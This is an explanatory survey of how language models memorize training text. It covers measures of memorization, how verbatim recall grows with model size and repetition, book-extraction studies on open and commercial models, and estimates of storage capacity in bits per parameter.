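# Why larger language models memorize more, and what that means for controlling their capabilities

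## What it means for a language model to memorize

A language model memorizes a text when training leaves information in the model about that particular text, beyond the general patterns it shares with many others. The clearest sign is verbatim recall, where the model continues a passage from a novel, a software license or somebody's email word for word. Larger models do this more than smaller ones. That matters for privacy and copyright, and also for whether a developer can build a large, capable model that lacks a particular text or field of knowledge. Researchers define "memorize" in several precise ways, and the same sentence can count as memorized under one definition but not another.

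A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the model on a large collection of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They do this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. The text contains far more tokens than the model has parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The model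 can therefore retain only a little about most individual passages.

A trained language model extends a prompt one token at a time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same text. Sampling, which many deployed systems use, draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens these probabilities, and a top-k limit discards all but the k most probable tokens.

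### Four measures

In the standard test, researchers take a passage they know is in the training data, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the number this way when given the first four words, the number is extractable with four words of context. The suffix is usually 50 tokens long, roughly 25 to 37 words depending on the text. The definition specifies k because a model often reproduces a passage when given a longer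 prefix but not a shorter one.

A single greedy run can miss text that the model very nearly produces. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show this with Pythia 12B, an open research model. For one training passage the first 36 tokens of the suffix came out right. At the next position the correct token ranked second, greedy decoding took the other one, and the output never got back on track. Yet under top-k sampling the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole suffix. Their measure, probabilistic extraction, therefore counts tries. If q is the probability of producing the suffix in one try, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For that chance to reach a chosen level p,

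n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

With q at 16.2 percent, 4 tries give slightly better than even odds and 14 give more than 90 percent. These odds can be calculated without running the tries, because q is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, which one pass through the model provides. Researchers still have to choose a cutoff for counting a passage as extractable, and passages close to it can change sides when the context changes. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) found that when other documents were put in front of the prefix, strongly stored passages mostly stayed extractable, while some borderline passages stopped being extractable and others became extractable.

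Label memorization compares what a model does with what it would have done without the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for classifiers, models that assign a label y to an input x, such as the word "bird" to a photograph. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S) − Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained on S without example i).

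Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the difference exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5. The model then fits the example well but would not have predicted its label from the rest of the data. Memorization differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training set so closely that it performs worse on new data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) stress this distinction in *SoK*, a survey of the field, partly because memorizing rare examples can improve predictions on new ones. A theorem of Feldman's explains when this happens.

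In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the formula to text, using the share of tokens predicted correctly instead of whether the label was correct. For each dataset, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then compared accuracy on a given document between the models trained on it and the models that were not. An announcement typed in capital letters scored 0.65, while stock-option notices built from a template, with many near-copies in the data, scored about 0.04. The method isolates the effect of training on a document well, but training a frontier model 400 times is impractical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) is one attempt at a method that needs less compute.

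Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits. A model that gives a text probability q can serve to compress it to about −log₂ q bits, so well-predicted text takes little space. Part of that saving comes from general knowledge of the language and the subject, which they class as generalization. To remove this part they bring in a reference model that stands for the source of the data, in practice often a larger model trained on a much wider collection. Unintended memorization of a text x is the extra saving that the trained model provides:

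mem(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that the listed models allow. No program can compute that length exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from probabilities. The difference then comes to log₂(q_trained / q_reference), or to zero if the reference model predicts the text at least as well. The most bits that a model can store about its training data is its capacity.

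Membership inference is the related task of determining from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a cutoff. The model does not have to reproduce any text for this to work. Morris and colleagues found cases where membership inference was nearly always right even though no training text could be extracted.

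### Where the measures disagree

The table shows roughly how three pieces of training text would score: a phone number that occurs once, a famous opening paragraph that occurs thousands of times, and a line giving the value of 2^100, which the model can calculate. The figures for the phone number are based on invented but plausible probabilities.

| | Phone number, one copy | Famous opening, thousands of copies | Value of 2^100 |
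|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable by greedy decoding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tries needed under sampling | About 700 for even odds | One or a few | One or a few |
| Label memorization (by token) | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Unintended memorization | About 13 of 23 bits | Depends on the reference model | Near zero |

Suppose the phone number has seven random digits, each a separate token, and the trained model gives the whole number a probability of 1 in 1,000 after its prefix. Six of the digits rank first and one ranks second. Greedy decoding gets that one digit wrong, so the number is not extractable. A user who samples about 700 times still has an even chance of seeing it, and Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check such numbers by other means. The trained model gets six of the seven digits right, while a model trained without the document would get about one in ten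 right, a difference of about 0.76. That difference would almost vanish if only the complete number counted as correct, so the choice of metric matters a good deal. A reference model that can only guess gives the number a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is about 23 bits. The trained model's 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits, or 13 fewer.

A model can reproduce the famous paragraph within a few tries. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama 1 model with 30 billion parameters produced a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of about 35 percent per try, which means fewer than three tries on average. For comparison, a 50-token suffix whose every token had a 90 percent probability would come out about once in 200 tries. Yet label memorization is close to zero, because deleting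 one copy of the paragraph leaves thousands of others. The score in bits depends on the reference model. If that model was trained on a wide enough collection, it recites the paragraph too, and the unintended memorization disappears. The score would be far higher with a reference model whose training data lacked the paragraph. Two of the four measures can therefore be at or near zero for the passage that is recalled most completely of the three examples.

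Morris and colleagues use the power of two to show a problem with extraction. The model completes the training line exactly, and so passes both extraction tests, but it would have done so even if it had never been trained on that line.

### Whether extraction proves memorization

Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text does not prove that a model has stored it. With the right prompt, people can make a model output almost any string. They think that limiting the prompt to the true preceding text is not enough, because the model may still complete the passage by generalizing. When they trained small models on deduplicated web text, the extraction rate on training passages fell as the training set grew, until it nearly matched the rate on passages outside the training set. They attribute all the remaining successes to generalization. The objection matters in practice because litigants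 cite extraction results and developers publish extraction rates when they release models.

An experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, seems to support the same conclusion. They collected passages that their models completed verbatim, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the design on another model and reports finding many software licenses and other boilerplate in the search for such passages.

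Critics are right that a prompt can coerce a model into producing text it hasn't memorized. A chatbot will repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* if the user types it in and asks for it back, but Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this is no evidence of memorization. Subtler prompts can also coerce outputs. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used an automatic prompt search to make Llama 2 13B output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. A simple remedy is to prompt the model with the text that came before a passage in its training data. This avoids most of the problem because nobody has tuned that text to bring out the passage.

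A model can sometimes complete a passage by generalizing, without having memorized it, so a test of memorization needs a control. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo models with passages from the Pile, the open collection on which those models were trained, using a sample weighted toward repeated text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, a gap too large to be explained by better prediction in general.

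The control can also be text that the same model was not trained on. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5 percent of the older passages, and the false-positive rate calibrated on the newer ones was 1.8 percent. With 50-token suffixes, the two figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the single match among the newer passages turned out to be contamination from the training data. Hayes and colleagues ran a similar check on emails with Pythia 2.8B. With 500,000 tries per email, the model reached a 90 percent chance of reproducing the email for 4.4 percent of training emails and 0.3 percent of emails outside the training data.

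These controls answer most of the objection. When Liu and colleagues used stricter filters that also caught partial copies, the share of deleted passages that the model still produced fell from 40 percent to about 1 percent. They attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and predictable patterns such as counting. Their result mainly shows how hard it is to say when a text is "in" a dataset. The experiment by Morris and colleagues removed repetition from the start, and repetition is a large part of what makes passages extractable. Its results apply to the average unrepeated passage in a big dataset and provide little information about a passage with a thousand copies. Even without repetition, they found exceptions. A model with only 20 million parameters reproduced an entire Japanese sequence from a single token.

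Loose measurement can overstate memorization. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Cooper objects that the figure counted any run of five matching words, that the prompts contained detailed plot summaries, and that there was no control using text outside the training data. The paper also reports unbroken matching runs of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

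A model can store text that no one could practically extract. To test for memorization of whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a more recent book by the same author as a control. In Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages more probable than anything in the control's own prose, which is evidence of memorization. Only 12.3 percent would come out verbatim within 100,000 tries, and some of the rest was so improbable that sampling it would take longer than the age of the universe. Failure to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

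### Text, facts and abilities

Recalling a text means producing its exact words, while knowing a fact does not depend on exact wording. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the example that Paris is the capital of France, a specific piece of information that is not tied to any particular sentence in the training data. A researcher can test whether a model knows a fact by asking about it in new words, and whether it has an ability, such as adding numbers or drawing a conclusion from premises, by giving it problems that no training document contains.

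Merullo and colleagues also offer evidence that verbatim recall, factual knowledge and general abilities are partly separable inside a model. They ranked directions in some of the model's weights by curvature, which is roughly how sharply the loss, averaged over much data, changes when the weights move in that direction. Then they removed the flattest directions. Verbatim recall fell to between 3 and 16 percent of its former level, while logical reasoning stayed at 95 to 106 percent. Recall of facts from memory fell to 74 to 86 percent. Arithmetic, which one might expect to behave like other abilities, fell to 66 to 74 percent. It seems to rely on narrow, specialized parts of the weights, much as factual recall does.

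What counts as success depends on whether a developer wants to stop a model from reciting text or to remove what it learned from that text. A developer with a copyright problem needs to stop the recitation and may want to keep the facts. Removing a dangerous field of knowledge is harder, because a model that cannot recite any page of a virology textbook may still answer questions about its contents.

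## How recall of training text grows with model size

The claim that larger models reproduce more of their training data comes mainly from one 2022 experiment. Carlini and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Because the Pile is open, the researchers could take prompts from it and check each completion against the original, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial models.

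Testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers drew a sample. A random sample would have contained almost no passages with hundreds of copies, because such passages are rare. The researchers therefore balanced the sample by length and number of copies. For each length up to 500 tokens, in steps of 50, they sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies (6 to 8, for example, or 724 to 861) and took 1,000 from each band. This gave about 50,000 passages per length and 500,000 in all. The model received everything but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce those 50 exactly, under greedy decoding.

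The share of passages that a model completed rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters:

share extractable (%) ≈ c + 19 × log₁₀(number of parameters),

where c is a constant that depends on the sample. Doubling a model's size adds about 6 points, and going from the smallest of the four models to the largest, a factor of 48, adds about 32. The line accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation between the models. That is an impressive fit, though four models from one family are a slim basis for a law, and the line has to bend somewhere because no model can complete more than 100 percent of the passages.

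Larger models do not seem to complete more passages simply because they predict all text better. GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, completed about 6 percent of the passages, while GPT-Neo completed about 40 percent. Stronger evidence is that the larger GPT-2 models did not pull ahead of the smaller ones to a comparable degree, as they should have if general skill explained the trend.

These percentages are useful only for comparing models, not for estimating how much of the Pile a model can reproduce. The balanced sample gives passages with 800 copies the same weight as passages with seven, and different bands would have produced different figures. To get absolute rates, Carlini and colleagues drew another 100,000 passages uniformly at random. With 950 tokens of context, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7 percent of them, the smallest model 4 percent, and the largest GPT-2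 model 2 percent. Growth looks much slower in this sample, with the rate less than doubling over a 48-fold increase in size. The researchers conclude that at least 1 percent of the Pile, about 8 gigabytes, is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2.

### Repetition and prompt length

The same experiment produced two more log-linear trends. In one, the share of passages that models completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. Given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6 percent of the passages that occur 100 times. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but they did complete some, so removing duplicates lowers recall without ending it.

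The number of times a passage appears in the training data does not always predict how well a model recalls it. Carlini and colleagues found passages with thousands of copies that the largest model failed to complete, though in many of these it got wrong only characters that made no difference to the meaning. They also found that T5 models, which learn to fill in deleted words, recalled passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. The group with fewer copies consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

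Recall also grows with the length of the prompt. The same 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the balanced sample when given 50 tokens of context and 65 percent when given 450. A short prompt may fit many documents, while a long one narrows the possibilities to a single document, so the model reproduces some memorized passages only when the prompt is long. Satvaty and colleagues saw the same pattern in three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when they lengthened the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens. With longer prefixes, the choice of other documents placed before the prefix also had less effect.

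Prompt length can greatly affect how much of a single work a model reproduces. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The gains tapered off, and they could not extract some passages of other books at any length they tried. A recall rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt length. Tests with short prompts understate what a model has stored, but tests with long prompts overstate what an ordinary user is likely to see, because someone who doesn't already have the text cannot supply 800 tokens of it.

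Recall also depends on where the prompt begins. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained under the same conditions. Both recalled the opening of a repeated excerpt far better than stretches from random places inside it. The smaller model recalled less throughout, and it so rarely reproduced the randomly placed stretches exactly that the comparison had to use partial overlap with the original instead.

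### Which texts account for the growth

Carlini and colleagues found that the passages reproduced by models of every size were mostly code snippets and heavily duplicated texts, such as open-source licenses. When only the largest model completed a passage correctly, the smaller models' wrong completions were often plausible. One prompt, taken from a page of quotations, ended with "A new idea is first". The 6-billion-parameter model completed the saying as it appears on the page, credited it to William James, and continued correctly to the next quotation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model got the first several words right, then invented an ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model made up a different saying and credited Thomas Paine. The smallest model repeated itself about being a man of principle. All but the smallest model had learned the format of a quotations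 page, but only the largest had memorized this passage.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted recalled passages into three groups. Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the data, such as licenses, Bible verses and website boilerplate. Reconstruction covers passages that repeat the same few tokens or count upward, which a model can complete without having stored them. Recollection covers the rest, which have few copies and no such pattern. They sorted every passage for which the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, could reproduce the next 32 tokens from a 32-token prompt. These models all trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size.

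All three groups grew with model size, but at different rates. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 percent of recalled passages in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest. Reconstruction barely increased, apparently because even a tiny model can learn to count or repeat itself. Recitation remained the majority at every size, so most of the additional passages a larger model recalls are probably repeated text, even though the share of rare text rises. Recollection's share also rose during training in the 12-billion-parameter model, so repeated exposure to the same boilerplate cannot fully explain why recall builds up.

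Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the natural-language text in the "recollection" group was legal or religious, which one would expect to be widespread. They suspect that the models store small differences between versions, such as the wording of a verse in one translation or the numbering of one edition of a statute. If so, a passage can be rare as an exact string and still have hundreds of close variants in the data. Some recollected passages may have been seen only once, but the growth of recollection is weaker evidence that larger models keep isolated documents than that they keep finer detail, for which it is good evidence.

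Better prediction also contributes to the growth in extraction of text that occurs only once. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* reports results for such passages, using a correction that discounts statistically common endings. The raw and corrected counts of extractable passages both rose with model size, but the corrected count was generally a shrinking share of the raw count. When the ending was a four-token name, as many as 90 percent of the apparent successes failed the correction. These results are compatible with the flat GPT-2 scores, because that control used 50-token endings and a sample full of repeated text. For unrepeated text, especially with short endings, a rising extraction rate overstates the rise in memorization.

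### Repeated training on the same articles

Carlini's experiment used existing models, so the researchers could not control what the models had seen or how often. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) controlled the repetition and used much larger models. They took already trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and trained them further on long English Wikipedia articles. They used four groups of 200 articles. The models trained on one group once, another four times and another six times, while the last group was left out of this further training as a control. The researchers counted an article as memorized if the model reproduced its final 50 tokens exactly when given the text before them.

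| Model size | Articles memorized |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 billion parameters | Under 1% on average after up to six passes |
| 70 billion (Llama 2) | 47% after six passes |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.1) | 67% after six passes |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | Over 10% of the control articles before the experiment began |

The models with 70 billion parameters also memorized roughly 5 percent of articles after a single pass. Singh and colleagues call this catastrophic memorization and suggest that it begins above a certain model size. If that is right, removing duplicates from the training data would not be enough to prevent memorization of a document that occurs once.

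Much of the apparent threshold between 13 and 70 billion parameters could come from the test itself, which counts an ending only if all 50 tokens are right. If a model gets each token right 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes about 0.5 percent of the endings. At 99 percent per token, it completes about 61 percent. A steady improvement in recall per token can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed endings. The experiment also included no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so it cannot show how abrupt the change is.

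Surprisingly, Singh and colleagues found that the 405-billion-parameter model memorized new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. They think the likely cause is that they used the same training settings, including the learning rate, for every model, and that a model of this size needs different ones. They also had the resources for only one run at 405 billion parameters, compared with three at 70 billion and five for the smaller models. This is too little evidence to show that the trend with size reverses, but it does show that recall depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size. The 20-point gap between two 70-billion-parameter models supports the same conclusion.

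The 405-billion-parameter model's score on the control articles is in one respect more informative than the other scores, because it reflects ordinary pretraining. The other scores come from tests run right after the models were trained on the articles, with little time for forgetting. The 405-billion-parameter model had presumably seen the control articles long before, among trillions of other tokens, and could still complete more than a tenth of them. None of the smaller Llama 3.1 models showed recall on that scale without the extra training.

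### Why most books are barely recalled and a few almost whole

Recall varies greatly from one text to another, which average rates don't show. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Starting at every tenth character in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated its probability of producing the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

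Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6 percent of the passages in a random sample of Books3, and most of the 200 books had less than 2 percent of their text extractable. But Cooper and colleagues could extract effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book from the same model. Given only its opening few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The table shows how much of Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* can be extracted at three levels of reliability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who was a plaintiff in a copyright suit against Meta.

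| Book and model | At least 1 try in 100 | At least 1 try in 10 | At least 1 try in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Harry Potter, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Harry Potter, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

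Recall grows with model size across a collection of books, but it doesn't have to grow for every book in it. Larger models recalled far more of Harry Potter but essentially no more of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, where the 12-billion-parameter model even came out slightly ahead at the strictest level.

Repetition is the most likely reason for the difference. People quote, excerpt and repost a famous novel across the web, so a model trains on its sentences many times even if the training data contain the whole book only once. The best evidence comes from short passages. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues could extract a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models had all memorized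 the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain lines that are widely copied online.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) asked 56 models for the next word at random points in 37 well-known texts. The models largely agreed on which texts were easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average was 0.43 for four obscure texts. This agreement between models from rival companies suggests that the ranking comes from how often each text appears on the public web. For whole books, the explanation remains an inference because Meta has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can count the copies.

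Long passages then widen the gap, because the token probabilities multiply. A model reproduces a 50-token passage once in a thousand tries if it gives the tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87 percent, and every second try if the average is 98.6 percent. So a book that a model predicts only somewhat better than another can be hundreds of times easier to extract. The divide also appears at the far lower threshold that Cooper and colleagues later set with their control books, so the one-in-a-thousand cutoff does not create it. By that lower threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but effectively nothing of the novel *Killer Instinct*.

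Cooper and colleagues picked half of the 200 Books3 titles at random and chose the other half by hand, partly because they expected popular books to show more recall. The proportion of heavily memorized books among the 200 is therefore probably higher than in the whole collection. The random half did include at least one book with high recall, Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, about 49 percent of which was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B.

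Commercial models can also recall nearly all of some books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025, mostly on books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. It measured the share of a book that a model produced in order and nearly word for word, counting only matches of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, the shares were 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude also produced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts yielded 10 percent of a book or less. The models produced none of a novel published in July 2025, which was too late for any of them to have trained on it.

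These results show that models other than Llama can also recall a famous book almost completely, even in products with safeguards against it. Ahmed and colleagues stress that the figures do not rank the models, because the settings differed from one model to the next. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0 percent because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is a poor measure of how much it had memorized. The results also do not directly show the effect of size, since none of the four developers publishes a parameter count.

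### Comparisons across model families

Models within a family usually share their data, training method and way of splitting text into tokens, and differ mainly in size. Models from different families differ in all of these at once. When Carlini and colleagues repeated their test on other models, recall in Meta's OPT family again rose with size but was far lower overall. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters recalled less of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million, which is about 500 times smaller. OPT's developers had trained it on a collection that only partly overlaps with the Pile and from which they had removed duplicates, so Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation had reduced memorization or OPT had memorized other text.

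The training task also matters. Larger T5 models recalled more, but one with 3 billion parameters recalled only 3.5 percent of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data, compared with 53.6 percent for GPT-Neo. The two tests differ somewhat, since T5 fills in scattered gaps in a text and GPT-Neo continues a text.

Newer comparisons are just as uneven. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that recall grows nearly log-linearly with size in several open families, but at rates that differ widely between families. StarCoder, a family built for programming, had the highest recall rate, close to 10 percent, and OLMo 1 had the lowest. OLMo 3 recalled less than OLMo 2 at the same size, even though it is more capable. In contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models usually recalled more of a given book than older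 ones of about the same size. A newer or more capable model may therefore recite either more or less than its predecessor.

Models of similar size can memorize very different amounts of the same book. About 49 percent of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9 percent from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 percent from Qwen 2.5 72B. The DeepSeek and Qwen developers may have trained on less of the book or on fewer copies of it. That cannot fully explain such differences, because similar models also differed on books such as Harry Potter, which all of their developers had very probably included in full.

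Much of the scatter between model families disappears when researchers test only texts that probably appear many times in every developer's training data. Nikolić therefore chose texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Across 19 models from several developers, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, a single next-word accuracy score accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of model size. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, every estimate fell within a factor of two of the actual size. Predicting one word at a time is much easier than reciting 50 tokens, and a model can do it partly through general skill. Still, the result suggests that much of the scatter comes from differences in how often models saw the texts in training, and that size predicts recall well once that exposure is roughly equal.

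Nikolić's measurements are also the closest evidence on models released in 2026. All 19 of those models are dense, which means they use every parameter for every token. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. The mixture-of-experts models recalled less than their total size would suggest. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro each have about 1 trillion parameters, but Kimi K2.5 performed like a dense model of 667 billion and MiMo-V2-Pro like one of 198 billion. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, performed like a dense model of 118 billion. There is no fixed ratio between a model's total size and the size of the dense model it matches.

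For commercial models, the method can only estimate size. These estimates assume that recall rises with size, so they cannot test whether it does. The underlying scores do show how recall changed between model generations. GPT-5.4 predicted the famous texts only slightly better than the much older GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Flash did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

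## How much a model can store

Recall rates measure how many passages a model reproduces, but they don't show how much a model of a given size could store in total. Morris and colleagues measured this total, the model's capacity, by training models on strings of random tokens. These strings have no grammar, facts or other patterns, so a model cannot infer one part of a string from another. If it predicts a string better than chance after training, it must have stored information about that string.

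The researchers generate the strings themselves, so they know exactly how much information the data contain. It takes log₂ V bits to specify a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, and N strings of S tokens therefore contain N × S × log₂ V bits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 and strings of 64 tokens, the usual setting in these experiments, that is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. With a trained model, a string x to which the model gives the probability p(x) takes only log₂(1/p(x)) bits, and the saving over the whole dataset is the information that the model has stored:

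memorized bits = N × S × log₂ V − Σ log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all N strings. If a string takes 704 bits without the model and 100 bits with it, the model holds 604 bits about that string.

Researchers must then repeat the measurement with larger and larger sets of strings. A model stores a small dataset completely, so the total at first rises with the amount of data. Beyond a certain point the total levels off, and the model stores less about each string as more are added. The model's capacity is the highest total across all dataset sizes.

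Morris and colleagues did this for models built like GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and trained each for a million steps. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters can therefore hold about 5,100 of the 704-bit strings. When the researchers varied the length of the strings or the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of strings, the same rate predicted how much a model would store, with average errors below 2 percent. The figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

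Most of these models kept each parameter as a 16-bit number but stored an average of 3.51 bits in it, less than a quarter of the available space. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83 bits.

### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have trained models on different data and mostly found lower rates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of up to 20 million invented people and counted the bits in facts such as birth dates and employers. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used strings of 100 random zeros and ones and showed the models some strings far more often than others. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained models to learn a random label for each short input. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*,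 returned to random token strings and trained a small existing model on them for up to 256,000 steps.

| What the models stored | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random token strings, models trained from scratch | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Random token strings, existing model trained further | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Facts in invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 2 |
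| Random 100-bit strings of unequal frequency | Up to 57 million | 0.5 to 1 |
| Random labels | 5,500 to 21,000 | 0.8 |

Capacity estimates differ partly because studies train models for different lengths of time. Tan and colleagues got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, so a study that stops training early will report a lower capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li got 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures to each fact, and needed about 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits.

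The studies also count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss only on the tokens that carry facts, so their total leaves out what the models learned about the wording of the biographies. But the 2 bits they did count are knowledge that a model can use, since after some fine-tuning it could answer questions such as when a given person was born. This knowledge also survived rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training, while rounding to 4 bits cut the rate to 0.7.

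Nguyen and colleagues credited a model with all 100 bits of a string if it predicted at least 90 percent of them correctly, and with none otherwise. Because of how they sampled the strings, the rarest appeared only about 40 times in the longer runs, while the most common appeared about 4 million times. They acknowledge that the estimate may depend on the threshold, the sampling and the training method. Song and Ye used tiny models and two techniques that work against memorization: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. That setup suited their main subject, generalization, but it probably makes 0.8 a poor estimate of how much a language model can store.

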